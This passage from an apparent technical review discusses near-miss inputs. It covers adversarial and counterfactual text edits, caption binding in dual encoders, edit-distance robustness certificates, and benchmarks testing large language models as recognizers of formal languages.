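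The oracle for a regular language is also exact, whereas people reached no consensus on 18 of the 100 few-pixel images, and some altered images don't belong to any class. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made changes so large that the object dissolved into coloured noise, while the network kept its original label with almost complete confidence. Adversarial training didn't prevent this. A separately trained network, used in place of human judges, recognized only 48.5 per cent of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images, and a pilot study with five people also found a gap. Tramèr and colleagues would not count an unrecognizable image as an invariance-based adversarial example, because the oracle assigns it no class ($\bot$). In a formal language, even a string that looks like noise is either a member or a non-member, so a recognizer's answer is always either right or wrong.

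Finally, the 2019 definitions require an adversary to create the altered input, but a near-miss string doesn't need one, because its distance to a language doesn't depend on any network or on how anyone found the string. Van der Poel and colleagues call their border-pair test sets adversarial, although they drew the pairs without using the networks they tested. The method for altering MNIST digits doesn't use the tested networks either.

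The difference affects how to interpret an error rate. Suppose a recognizer for parity misclassifies 1 per cent of 40-symbol strings, scattered at random. A test on randomly drawn border pairs would find errors on about 1 per cent of the strings. An attacker who starts from a correctly classified string and can try all 40 single flips would find an error about 33 per cent of the time.

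## Few-edit changes to natural-language text

Researchers make small edits to text to test either whether a classifier keeps its answer when the meaning stays the same or whether it changes its answer when the correct label changes. An automaton cannot label the edited sentence in either case.

### Edits meant to preserve the meaning

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced a fast way to find single-character changes that make a character-level classifier err. It uses the gradient to estimate which change would raise the classifier's loss most. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), notes that the approach also works on whole words. One purpose of finding such changes quickly was to train the classifier on them and make it more robust.

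Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) report more recent figures in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. They used a search method called Charmer on small convolutional networks, which slide a short window along the characters of a text. The table gives accuracy on the first 1,000 test texts, averaged over three training runs, for the network version that did best on unedited text.

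| Dataset | Task | No edits | One character | Two characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | topic of a news item | 74.8% | 62.2% | 46.5% |
| SST-2 | sentiment of a sentence | 70.0% | 48.8% | 30.7% |
| IMDB | sentiment of a film review | 74.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% |

The attack missed almost no texts that a single-character edit could make the classifier mislabel. Trying every such edit on AG-News, up to 85,686 per text, lowered accuracy only from 62.2 per cent under the attack to 62.1 per cent.

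These networks are a weak baseline. Abad Rocamora and colleagues constrained them during training to keep their answers stable, and the same design with ordinary training scored 86 to 89 per cent on SST-2. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how a large current model would do.

The exhaustive test also treats every edit as if it preserves meaning, but some edits change it. Changing one letter turns "this film is not funny" into "this film is now funny". A classifier that correctly changes its answer would fail the test on this sentence.

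### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) propose contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a group of inputs close to one test example, most of them with a different correct label. Experts on a dataset list the abilities it should test, then edit test examples by hand to probe those abilities. They do this without consulting a model, so that the edits don't target one model's particular weaknesses. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of this approach. One person can produce roughly 1,000 examples in about a week.

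One of the ten datasets asks which of two events happened first. In the original sentence, an officer "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of the events. Other edits are larger. To make a negative film review positive, the experts changed several phrases, including "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection", and left the rest unchanged.

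Accuracy was up to 25 per cent lower on contrast sets than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right. The equivalent for border pairs is the share in which the model classifies both strings correctly.

They supply no matching contrast sets for training, because a model could learn new shortcuts from them. They also point out that a contrast set can reveal a model's errors near an example but can't confirm that the model is correct on all nearby texts, since nobody can label them all. The same limit applies to a sample of border pairs.

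Minimal pairs apply the same idea to grammar. "The keys to the cabinet are missing" is grammatical, and replacing "are" with "is" makes it ungrammatical. Experimenters can give both sentences to a language model and check which one it assigns the higher probability. The same test works for bracket strings. It is less demanding than recognition because the model only has to rank two sentences, by however small a margin, whereas a recognizer has to separate them with a single threshold that also classifies every other string correctly.

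Gardner and colleagues made related sentence pairs for parsing, in which both sentences are grammatical but have different structures. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" attaches to "talks". If that phrase is replaced by "with great urgency", the new phrase attaches to "demanded".

### Training on counterfactual edits

Counterfactually augmented data consists of existing examples that people have edited until a different label is correct, and it is used for training as well as testing. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) reports results for natural language inference, where a classifier predicts whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The premise "a woman is asleep on a train" contradicts the hypothesis "a woman is reading", but changing "asleep"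 to "reading a novel" makes the premise imply the hypothesis.

Some revisions changed only the premise and others only the hypothesis. There were about twice as many revisions of each kind as original examples, enough for one revision per alternative label. Accuracy depended on both the training data and the test data:

| Training examples | Original test | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses | Both kinds of revision |
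|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% | 49.6% |
| 3,300 with revised premises | 50.6% | 66.3% | 50.1% | 58.2% |
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% | 64.3% |

The two rows with 8,300 examples are close to the comparison missing from MLRegTest and FLaRe, because they differ in the mixture of training data but not the amount. Including revised examples raised accuracy on revised tests by almost 12 points and lowered it on original tests by about 4. Training on sixty times as many original examples gave 64.3 per cent on revised tests, still slightly below the result with the mixed set. Training only on revised premises lowered accuracy on the original test to 50.6 per cent, so these edits worked better as an addition to ordinary examples than as a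 replacement.

The gap between the two kinds of revision suggests that the classifiers had learned to rely on words in the hypothesis. An LSTM that saw only the hypotheses scored 69 per cent on the test set of SNLI, the dataset from which the originals came, partly because some words are strong clues to the label. Gardner and colleagues cite the finding that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's examples of implication. A classifier that relies on such words gives the same answer even after someone revises the premise to change the correct label. Training the hypothesis-only LSTM on original and revised examples together lowered its accuracy on the SNLI test set to 44 per cent, because the same hypothesis now appeared with different labels.

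The revised tests came from the same editing process as the revised training data, so part of the gain may come from learning the editors' habits. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) identifies a related problem. It divides text features into robust ones, which determine the label, and spurious ones, which only happen to accompany it. Ideally, an edit changes all the robust features and leaves the spurious ones alone, so that the spurious features occur equally often with both labels. But editors who rely on simple patterns may change only some of the robust features. If they make every positive review negative by inserting "not", the word "gripping" also appears equally often with both labels, so it doesn't help a classifier predict the label during training, even though it is a robust feature.

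One remedy is to allow larger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used a language model to rewrite texts more freely so that they expressed the opposite sentiment. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classifiers on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on edits made by people. The smallest edit therefore isn't always the best one for teaching a classifier about natural language. A single-word change isolates one difference, as Winston's near-misses did, but a label in natural language usually depends on many features.

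### Captions that differ in one detail

Given a picture of a red car and a blue dog, image-caption matching models such as OpenAI's CLIP score the near-miss "a blue car and a red dog" almost as high as the correct caption, and sometimes higher. These models are dual encoders, which turn the image and the caption into separate vectors and use their inner product as the score. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) analyses how far the score should fall when a caption changes slightly.

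An idealized encoder assigns a vector to each pairing of an object with an attribute, such as "red car". It encodes a caption by adding these vectors and scaling the sum to length 1. If the vectors for different pairings are perpendicular and images use the same code, the correct caption scores 1. With $k$ objects, replacing one detail leaves $k-1$ of the $k$ pairings intact, so the score falls to $(k-1)/k$ and the margin over the wrong caption is $1/k$. Swapping two colours changes two pairings, so the margin is $2/k$. Adding an object keeps all the original pairings and only lengthens the sum before scaling, so the margin is $1-\sqrt{k/(k+1)}$.

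| Edit to the caption | 2 objects | 4 objects | 8 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an object | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Replace one detail | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Swap two attributes | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Lo also outlines an extension to captions with $m$ changed pairings, for which the margin is about $m/k$. The hardest wrong captions for this class of encoders are therefore one edit from the correct one (Lo counts a swap as one edit, although it replaces two words), and an encoder that handles those also handles the rest. Averaging shrinks the margin as the number of objects grows, much as it weakens the effect of one flipped symbol on a transformer's output.

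Lo cautions that, for encoders in general, a good margin on one-edit captions implies nothing about captions further away. The same is true of strings. For example, the rule for Repeat 01 described earlier rejects a string only when exactly one symbol is wrong, so it accepts strings with more wrong symbols.

The idealized margins also don't match how hard the edits are for deployed models. Swaps have the largest margin in the table, but models do worst on them in SugarCrepe, a benchmark of slightly altered captions. An encoder that represents only which words are present gives a caption and its swap the same vector, so the margin is zero. Training does little to discourage this, because models learn to score the right caption above others drawn mostly at random, which are almost never swaps. Lo proves that, if other captions are easy to tell apart, learning the pairings can reduce a model's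 loss by at most about $\log 2$ times the share of wrong captions with the same words as the right one.

The need to ignore harmless rewording also limits the margin. "A blue dog and a red car" means the same as the original caption, while the swap uses the same words but means something else. If a caption and its swap both have an inner product of at least $1-\delta$ with a neutral description, which lists the objects and colours without pairing them, the margin is at most $2\sqrt{2\delta}$. In 18 deployed models, the distance between the two captions' vectors was only 25 to 35 per cent of that limit, so the models could separate the captions further without treating rewordings less alike. NegCLIP, trained on swapped captions, came closest to the limit. It also differed from the other models in its training data and in how much of the network was trained, so the result can't be attributed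 to the swaps alone.

### Certificates from random deletion

A robustness certificate guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer to every input within a stated distance of a given one. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) presents a certificate for edit distance that works with any classifier. The method makes thousands of copies of the input and deletes each symbol from each copy independently with probability $p$. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label is the final answer.

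Let $\mu$ be the probability that a shortened copy gets this label, and suppose someone replaces $r$ symbols of the input. With probability $p^r$, the deletion removes all $r$ of them, and what remains is the same as if nobody had replaced anything. The replacements can therefore lower the label's probability only in the other cases, which have total probability $1-p^r$. For the edited input, the label still has probability at least

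$$\mu - 1 + p^r$$

Insertions and deletions can't do more damage than this. The answer stays the same as long as the bound is at least one half, so the certified radius is

$$r^* = \left\lfloor \frac{\log\left(\tfrac{3}{2}-\mu\right)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\mu = 0.95$, the radius is 5. In practice, $\mu$ is a lower bound estimated from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

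Even if every copy gets the same label, the radius can't exceed $\log \tfrac12 / \log p$. The results for a classifier that separates harmful from harmless program files show how closely the radius follows this limit, which the last column gives:

| Deletion probability | Accuracy | Median certified radius, in bytes | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
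| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

Without deletion the classifier scored 98.9 per cent. So for at least half the files, the answer hardly depended on which bytes remained, even after 99 per cent of them were deleted. The evidence for a file's class must be spread widely through the file.

Written text carries less redundant evidence. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to words, with a large pretrained transformer as the classifier and 90 per cent of the words deleted. On spam, the median radius was 6 words, again the largest possible, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. On IMDB, the median radius was 2 words and accuracy fell from 93.5 to 88.3 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment may depend more on single words such as "not". At this deletion rate, nine out of ten copies of a review lack any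 particular "not".

The newest version, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts, so that about the same number remains whatever the original length. Across four datasets, the mean certified radius was on average more than 50 per cent larger than with earlier methods, with little or no loss of accuracy. They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the earlier spam results, each extra word of radius multiplied the number of texts by more than a million, so this increase corresponds to only roughly five more words.

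### Certificates from a Lipschitz bound

The method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues computes a Lipschitz constant $G$ without random sampling. One character edit changes the gap between the scores of two classes by at most $G$. If the correct class leads another by $g$, closing the gap takes at least $g/G$ edits. The certified radius is the smallest value of $\lfloor g/G \rfloor$ over all the other classes.

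Abad Rocamora and colleagues find $G$ by bounding the effect of one edit on each layer and multiplying the bounds. Replacing a character changes the input to the first layer by at most the largest distance between two character vectors, and inserting or deleting one changes it by at most the length of the longest character vector. Each later layer can magnify the change by a factor that depends only on its weights. With ordinary training, $G$ is so large that the radius is zero. On SST-2, it was between 129 and 2,850, and no text got a certificate. They therefore divide each layer by its own bound during training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below.

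On AG-News, the network that scored 74.8 per cent on unedited text was both correct and certified on 38.8 per cent of texts for one character edit and 13.9 per cent for two. Trying every single-character edit showed that its answer was correct and stable on 62.1 per cent, so the bound failed to certify more than a third of these texts. Computing the bound took about a hundredth of a second per text, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds and was too slow to run for two edits. Results were better on a fake-news dataset, at 91.3 per cent for one edit and 75.3 per cent for two, though the test used only 50 texts.

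This approach doesn't yet cover transformers, which have no finite Lipschitz constant in their standard form. Huang and colleagues also note that it is much less accurate than random deletion and gives much smaller guarantees.

### When a certificate proves an error

A classifier that gives the same answer to both strings in a border pair gets one of them wrong, so a certificate of radius one at a correctly accepted member proves an error on every near-miss one edit away. For a recognizer of Repeat 01, such a certificate at 0101 proves 14 errors, because none of the 14 strings one edit away is in the language. At a member of length $n$, it proves $3n+2$ errors. Similarly, a certificate of radius one word at a correctly classified "He likes cat" proves an error on "He hates cat", an example from Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper.

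A certificate of radius one is harmless only for strings at least two edits from any string of the opposite class, such as members of "no aa" that contain no a.

Random deletion makes border pairs hard to classify even without a certificate. If the smoothed classifier gets both strings of a pair right, the bound above implies that $\mu$ is at most $\tfrac32 - p$ for each of them. This limit is 0.6 at a deletion rate of 90 per cent and 0.505 at 99.5 per cent, so the classifier must be close to a tie on both strings.

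Verified accuracy, the share of test texts on which a classifier is correct and provably stable, hides this drawback, as robust accuracy does for images. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues heavily penalized a large Lipschitz constant on SST-2, one network gave nearly every sentence the more common label. Its verified accuracy was 55.7 per cent. The corresponding network trained with their own method had learned more about sentiment, but its verified accuracy was 7.3 per cent.

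### Who decides whether the label changed

Natural language has no DFA to determine whether an edit changed the label, so the two research lines decide this in different ways. Work on attacks and certificates usually fixes a rule in advance, such as "at most two characters" or "only synonyms from this list", and assumes that every edit the rule allows preserves the label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in *AdaptDel* that edit distance is only a syntactic proxy for preserved meaning. Allowing only synonyms rules out replacing "likes" with "hates", but someone still has to decide which words are synonyms in a given sentence.

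Gardner and colleagues rely on experts, preferably the people who made the dataset, to judge how close two texts are and which label is correct. They consider automatic methods unsuitable for most label-changing edits, because a program that could make them reliably would usually have to be able to do the task already. Relying on experts limits the number of edits to what they have time to make, and makes the labels depend on how they understand the task.

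Whether an edit changes the correct label depends on the task as well as the sentence. Replacing "senator" with "striker" in "the senator gave a superb performance" changes the topic from politics to sport but leaves the sentiment the same. The correct label therefore changes for a topic classifier but not for a sentiment classifier, even when everyone agrees on what both sentences mean.

Whether a text counts as correct sometimes depends on a convention. If a picture shows a red car and a blue dog, the caption "a red car" is true but doesn't describe the whole picture. Lo treats it as wrong because that analysis requires a caption to list exactly what the image contains. Benchmarks don't test captions with a missing object, since these are correct under the ordinary reading.

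## Large language models as recognizers

A large language model can judge membership in a formal language without any training on it, because a user can describe the language in the prompt. These tests measure three abilities that are easy to confuse, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. To judge 01101 against Repeat 01, a model may have to apply a stated rule, such as "01 repeated zero or more times", infer the rule from examples such as 01, 0101 and 010101, or only give 0101 a higher probability than 01101.

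### Applying a grammar given in the prompt

In *RELIC*, Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the first ability with context-free grammars. Such a grammar is a set of rewriting rules, and its language is the set of strings the rules can produce from a start symbol. Each rule in RELIC replaces an intermediate symbol with either two intermediate symbols or one symbol of the final string. The model receives the whole grammar and a string, may reason in writing, and must end with yes or no.

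The benchmark has 200 randomly generated grammars with fewer than 500 rules of each kind. To make a member, a program begins with the start symbol and picks at random among the rules that apply until only final symbols remain. The aim was ten members and ten non-members at every length from 1 to 50, though some grammars have too few members at some lengths. (No grammar has a member of length 1, because the start symbol always becomes two symbols.)

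RELIC's non-members are uniformly random strings that the grammar can't generate, so the benchmark doesn't target near-misses. Petty and colleagues don't report how far these strings are from the language. Many are probably distant, but random non-members can also be close when nearly every string is a member, as in the language of strings without "aa" over a 64-letter alphabet. The benchmark's code can also make non-members by minimal edits to members. Petty and colleagues didn't use this option because the models already did badly on the easier random strings, but they recommend it for testing more advanced models.

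These are the average accuracies, with members and non-members weighted equally:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| o3 | 70.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 59.2% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 54.1% |
| gpt-4.1 | 53.9% |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 48.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.9% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the last four models are within one standard error of that.

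Most models did well on short strings and small grammars. Accuracy dropped quickly with length, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. It also fell as grammars grew, and every model was at or below chance on grammars with nearly 500 two-symbol rules.

Some models also favoured one answer. At length 50, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano accepted nearly everything, while gpt-4.1 rejected most strings at every length. A model that always gives the same answer does no better on distant strings than on near-misses, so failures on the harder half of RELIC have little to do with how close a string is to the language. Testing with near-misses would be more informative on short strings and small grammars, where the models can do the task.

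### From derivations to guesses

Petty and colleagues read the models' written reasoning where it was available. On one five-symbol string, gpt-4.1-mini listed the ways to split the string in two and found a complete derivation. On harder problems, models made mistakes partway through, or stopped looking for a derivation and guessed from features such as the string's length. One model was right to reject a string, but only by luck, because its reason was that the string lacked a particular symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

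The team then had GPT-5 sort the responses of the three GPT-4.1 models into attempts at a derivation and guesses. The share of attempts peaked at short lengths and then fell quickly. The amount of reasoning also peaked, at about a tenth of the permitted length, and then shrank. A standard parsing algorithm takes time proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so a model that applied one would have written more as the strings got longer.

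OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but these models also used fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) on longer strings. Petty and colleagues conclude that these models had also switched to guessing, and call this "quiet quitting". The evidence is indirect, since a token count doesn't show what the tokens contained.

Fine-tuning the two Gemma models on grammars, strings and correct answers made no statistically significant difference. The training data did not include derivations, and the team suggests that adding full derivations might be more effective. Both models are small, so the result is weak evidence about what fine-tuning could do for a larger one.

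Petty and colleagues tested the OpenAI models between 14 April and 1 May 2025, and searches in October 2026 found no RELIC scores for models released in 2026. These accuracies therefore may not reflect what current models can do.

Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026) test the same ability with other languages in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*. Their newer benchmark, ChomskyBench, has 115 tasks, ranging from regular languages to languages that require a Turing machine, a model of computation with unlimited memory. For example, a model may have to decide whether aaabbb belongs to the language of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, and it must show its steps as well as its answer. Performance fell as the languages became more complex. More computation kept improving the results, with no hard ceiling, but Dong and colleagues estimate that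 practical reliability would require a prohibitive amount of it. They attribute the limits to inefficiency, not to an absolute bound on what the models can compute.

### Learning a language from its members

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of strings from a language, but not its rule or any examples of non-members. Fine-tuning uses the examples to change the model's weights, while in-context learning keeps the weights fixed and puts the examples in the prompt before the test string. The experiments covered 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters and six languages, made by combining two grammars with three alphabets.

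In the main language, a string is a series of short blocks of digits whose order the grammar controls. One kind of block is 31 or 123, another is 65 or 645, and the third is 87 or 987. Every string has between 30 and 72 digits, so the language is finite and the test doesn't include strings much longer than those in training. The small transformers in FLaRe lost most of their accuracy on those longer strings.

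Ghosh and colleagues made non-members in two ways:

- **By editing.** They inserted, deleted or replaced symbols at random positions in a member. A parser checked that the result was outside the language, since deleting the 9 from 987, for example, leaves the string inside it.
- **By randomization.** They drew random strings over the same alphabet with the same distribution of lengths. On average these are a very large number of edits from the language.

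The models assigned each string a likelihood instead of answering yes or no. Their score, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen member of the language has a higher likelihood per symbol than a randomly chosen non-member. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In both modes, AUC rose with the number of edits. Near-misses were therefore harder to tell from members than distant strings, and random strings were a much easier test than strings one edit away. For non-members at distance one, the hardest setting, the averages for each model family were:

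| Model family | Fine-tuning, average over 1 to 1,024 examples | In-context learning, up to 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Opt | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Gemma | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The two columns use different numbers of examples, which favours fine-tuning. With equal numbers, fine-tuning still did better for most models, although Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B came close with in-context learning. Given enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99.

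An AUC of 0.99 guarantees that some probability threshold classifies at least 93 per cent of a balanced set correctly, while an AUC of 0.78 guarantees only 67 per cent. Finding the threshold requires labelled non-members. Even so, on this language and at these lengths, a fine-tuned model can evidently separate most one-edit non-members from members without having trained on any.

In-context learning also depended on which symbols the language used. With the same grammar, Qwen-2.5-7B did worst when the alphabet consisted of tokens that were very rare in its original training data. Changing the symbols affected performance more than changing the grammar did.

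### Good rankings of strings outside the language

A high AUC doesn't show where a model puts the boundary of the language it learned. Ghosh and colleagues also tested models that had learned the original language on a changed grammar, in which a block 123 became 132. The models still did well at ranking strings of the new language above non-members. But about 98 per cent of the new strings contain at least one changed block and so fall outside the original language. A recognizer for that language should reject them, however high they rank.

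A test with pairs of strings has the same limitation. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, used balanced brackets as a comparison task in a study of language models and brain scans. For each of three Dyck languages, with one, two or three types of bracket, they generated 1,024 pairs of 32-bracket strings. Each pair consisted of a balanced string and a copy with two neighbouring brackets swapped somewhere in the second half. A model succeeded if it gave the balanced string the higher probability.

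A swap counts as two edits, and no single edit can restore balance. An insertion or deletion makes the length odd, and a replacement leaves some type with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. All the unbalanced strings are therefore near-misses at distance two, and none of the pairs is a border pair.

OLMo-2 7B, an open model with published snapshots from its training, learned this task early, well before it learned to prefer grammatical English sentences, at around 10 billion tokens of training. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier suggest that the model may have learned to continue patterns from earlier in the same string, or that it may have detected adjacent symbols that can't occur together. For instance, swapping the middle brackets of `()[]` gives `([)]`, and `[)` can't occur in a balanced string. A two-symbol window is enough to detect that error, as it is for "no aa".

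The second reason can't explain success with one type of bracket, because all four possible pairs of neighbours occur in balanced strings. Separate scores for the three languages would help decide between the explanations, but the benchmark averages them. The study also rescaled the curves to compare when each ability appeared, so it is better evidence about timing than about accuracy.

### Inferring a regular expression from counterexamples

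A model can also output the rule it has inferred. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, the model receives labelled strings and proposes a regular expression, a formula such as $(01)^*$ that defines a regular language. A program with access to the target language compares it exactly with the proposed one and returns strings on which they disagree. This setup resembles L*, the algorithm used earlier to extract automata, except that the learner is a language model and the teacher has access to the correct language.

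The full method adds two steps. First, the model receives its previous explanation and the new counterexamples, and must work out what went wrong. Then a repair loop runs each new expression on all the counterexamples so far and sends the failures back to the model. This loop helped because models sometimes proposed expressions that contradicted examples already in the prompt, so inferring a rule and checking it against given strings are evidently separate skills.

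The table gives the share of target expressions that each model recovered. Star depth is the number of stars nested inside one another, so $(01)^*$ has depth 1 and $((01)^*1)^*$ has depth 2. Each figure comes from about 21 expressions over the letters a, b and c, with one run per expression.

| Model | Training strings | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | random | 52.4% | 14.3% | 19.0% |
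| GPT-oss-120B | counterexamples, full method | 100.0% | 85.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | random | 90.5% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | counterexamples, full method | 100.0% | 95.2% | 85.7% |

At depth 4, GPT-5.4 still recovered 85.7 per cent with the full method and GPT-oss-120B 38.1 per cent. GPT-5.4 gained less because it already did well with random strings.

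Counterexamples alone account for only part of the gain. Removing the repair loop lowered GPT-oss-120B's success at depth 2 from 85.7 to 66.7 per cent. The form of the counterexamples also mattered. The teacher groups similar ones into a pattern, such as `S[0-9]#run` for ten strings that differ only in a digit. When it gave individual strings instead, success at depth 2 was 47.6 per cent.

As with L*, a counterexample doesn't have to be a near-miss. It only has to contradict the current proposal.

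### When a program gives the answer

Software that runs a recovered expression classifies every string correctly, including near-misses of any length. The model itself might classify the same strings differently, but the experiment didn't test this.

The same applies when a model writes a membership test and runs it. For the largest RELIC problems, with fewer than 1,000 rules and 50 symbols, a standard parser needs on the order of $1{,}000 \times 50^3$, or 125 million, elementary steps. A computer can run these quickly, but they are far too many for a model to write out in text. A correct parser has no special difficulty with near-misses. The parser's answers show that the model understood the task and wrote working code, but not that the model's network can tell a member from a string one edit away.

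The program is the better choice for someone who only needs correct answers. It is also easier to check, because anyone can read the code, and for regular languages an algorithm can compare the expression with the target exactly.

Written reasoning falls between a direct answer and a program. The model carries out each step itself, so a mistake in a step is evidence about the model. But a model can succeed by working in many small steps where it fails by answering directly, as with the scratchpad for parity.

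A test of the learned recognizer therefore has to turn off code execution and ask the model for a yes or no on both strings of each border pair, once with written reasoning and once without. RELIC comes closest to this design, and its unused option for minimal edits could supply the near-misses.
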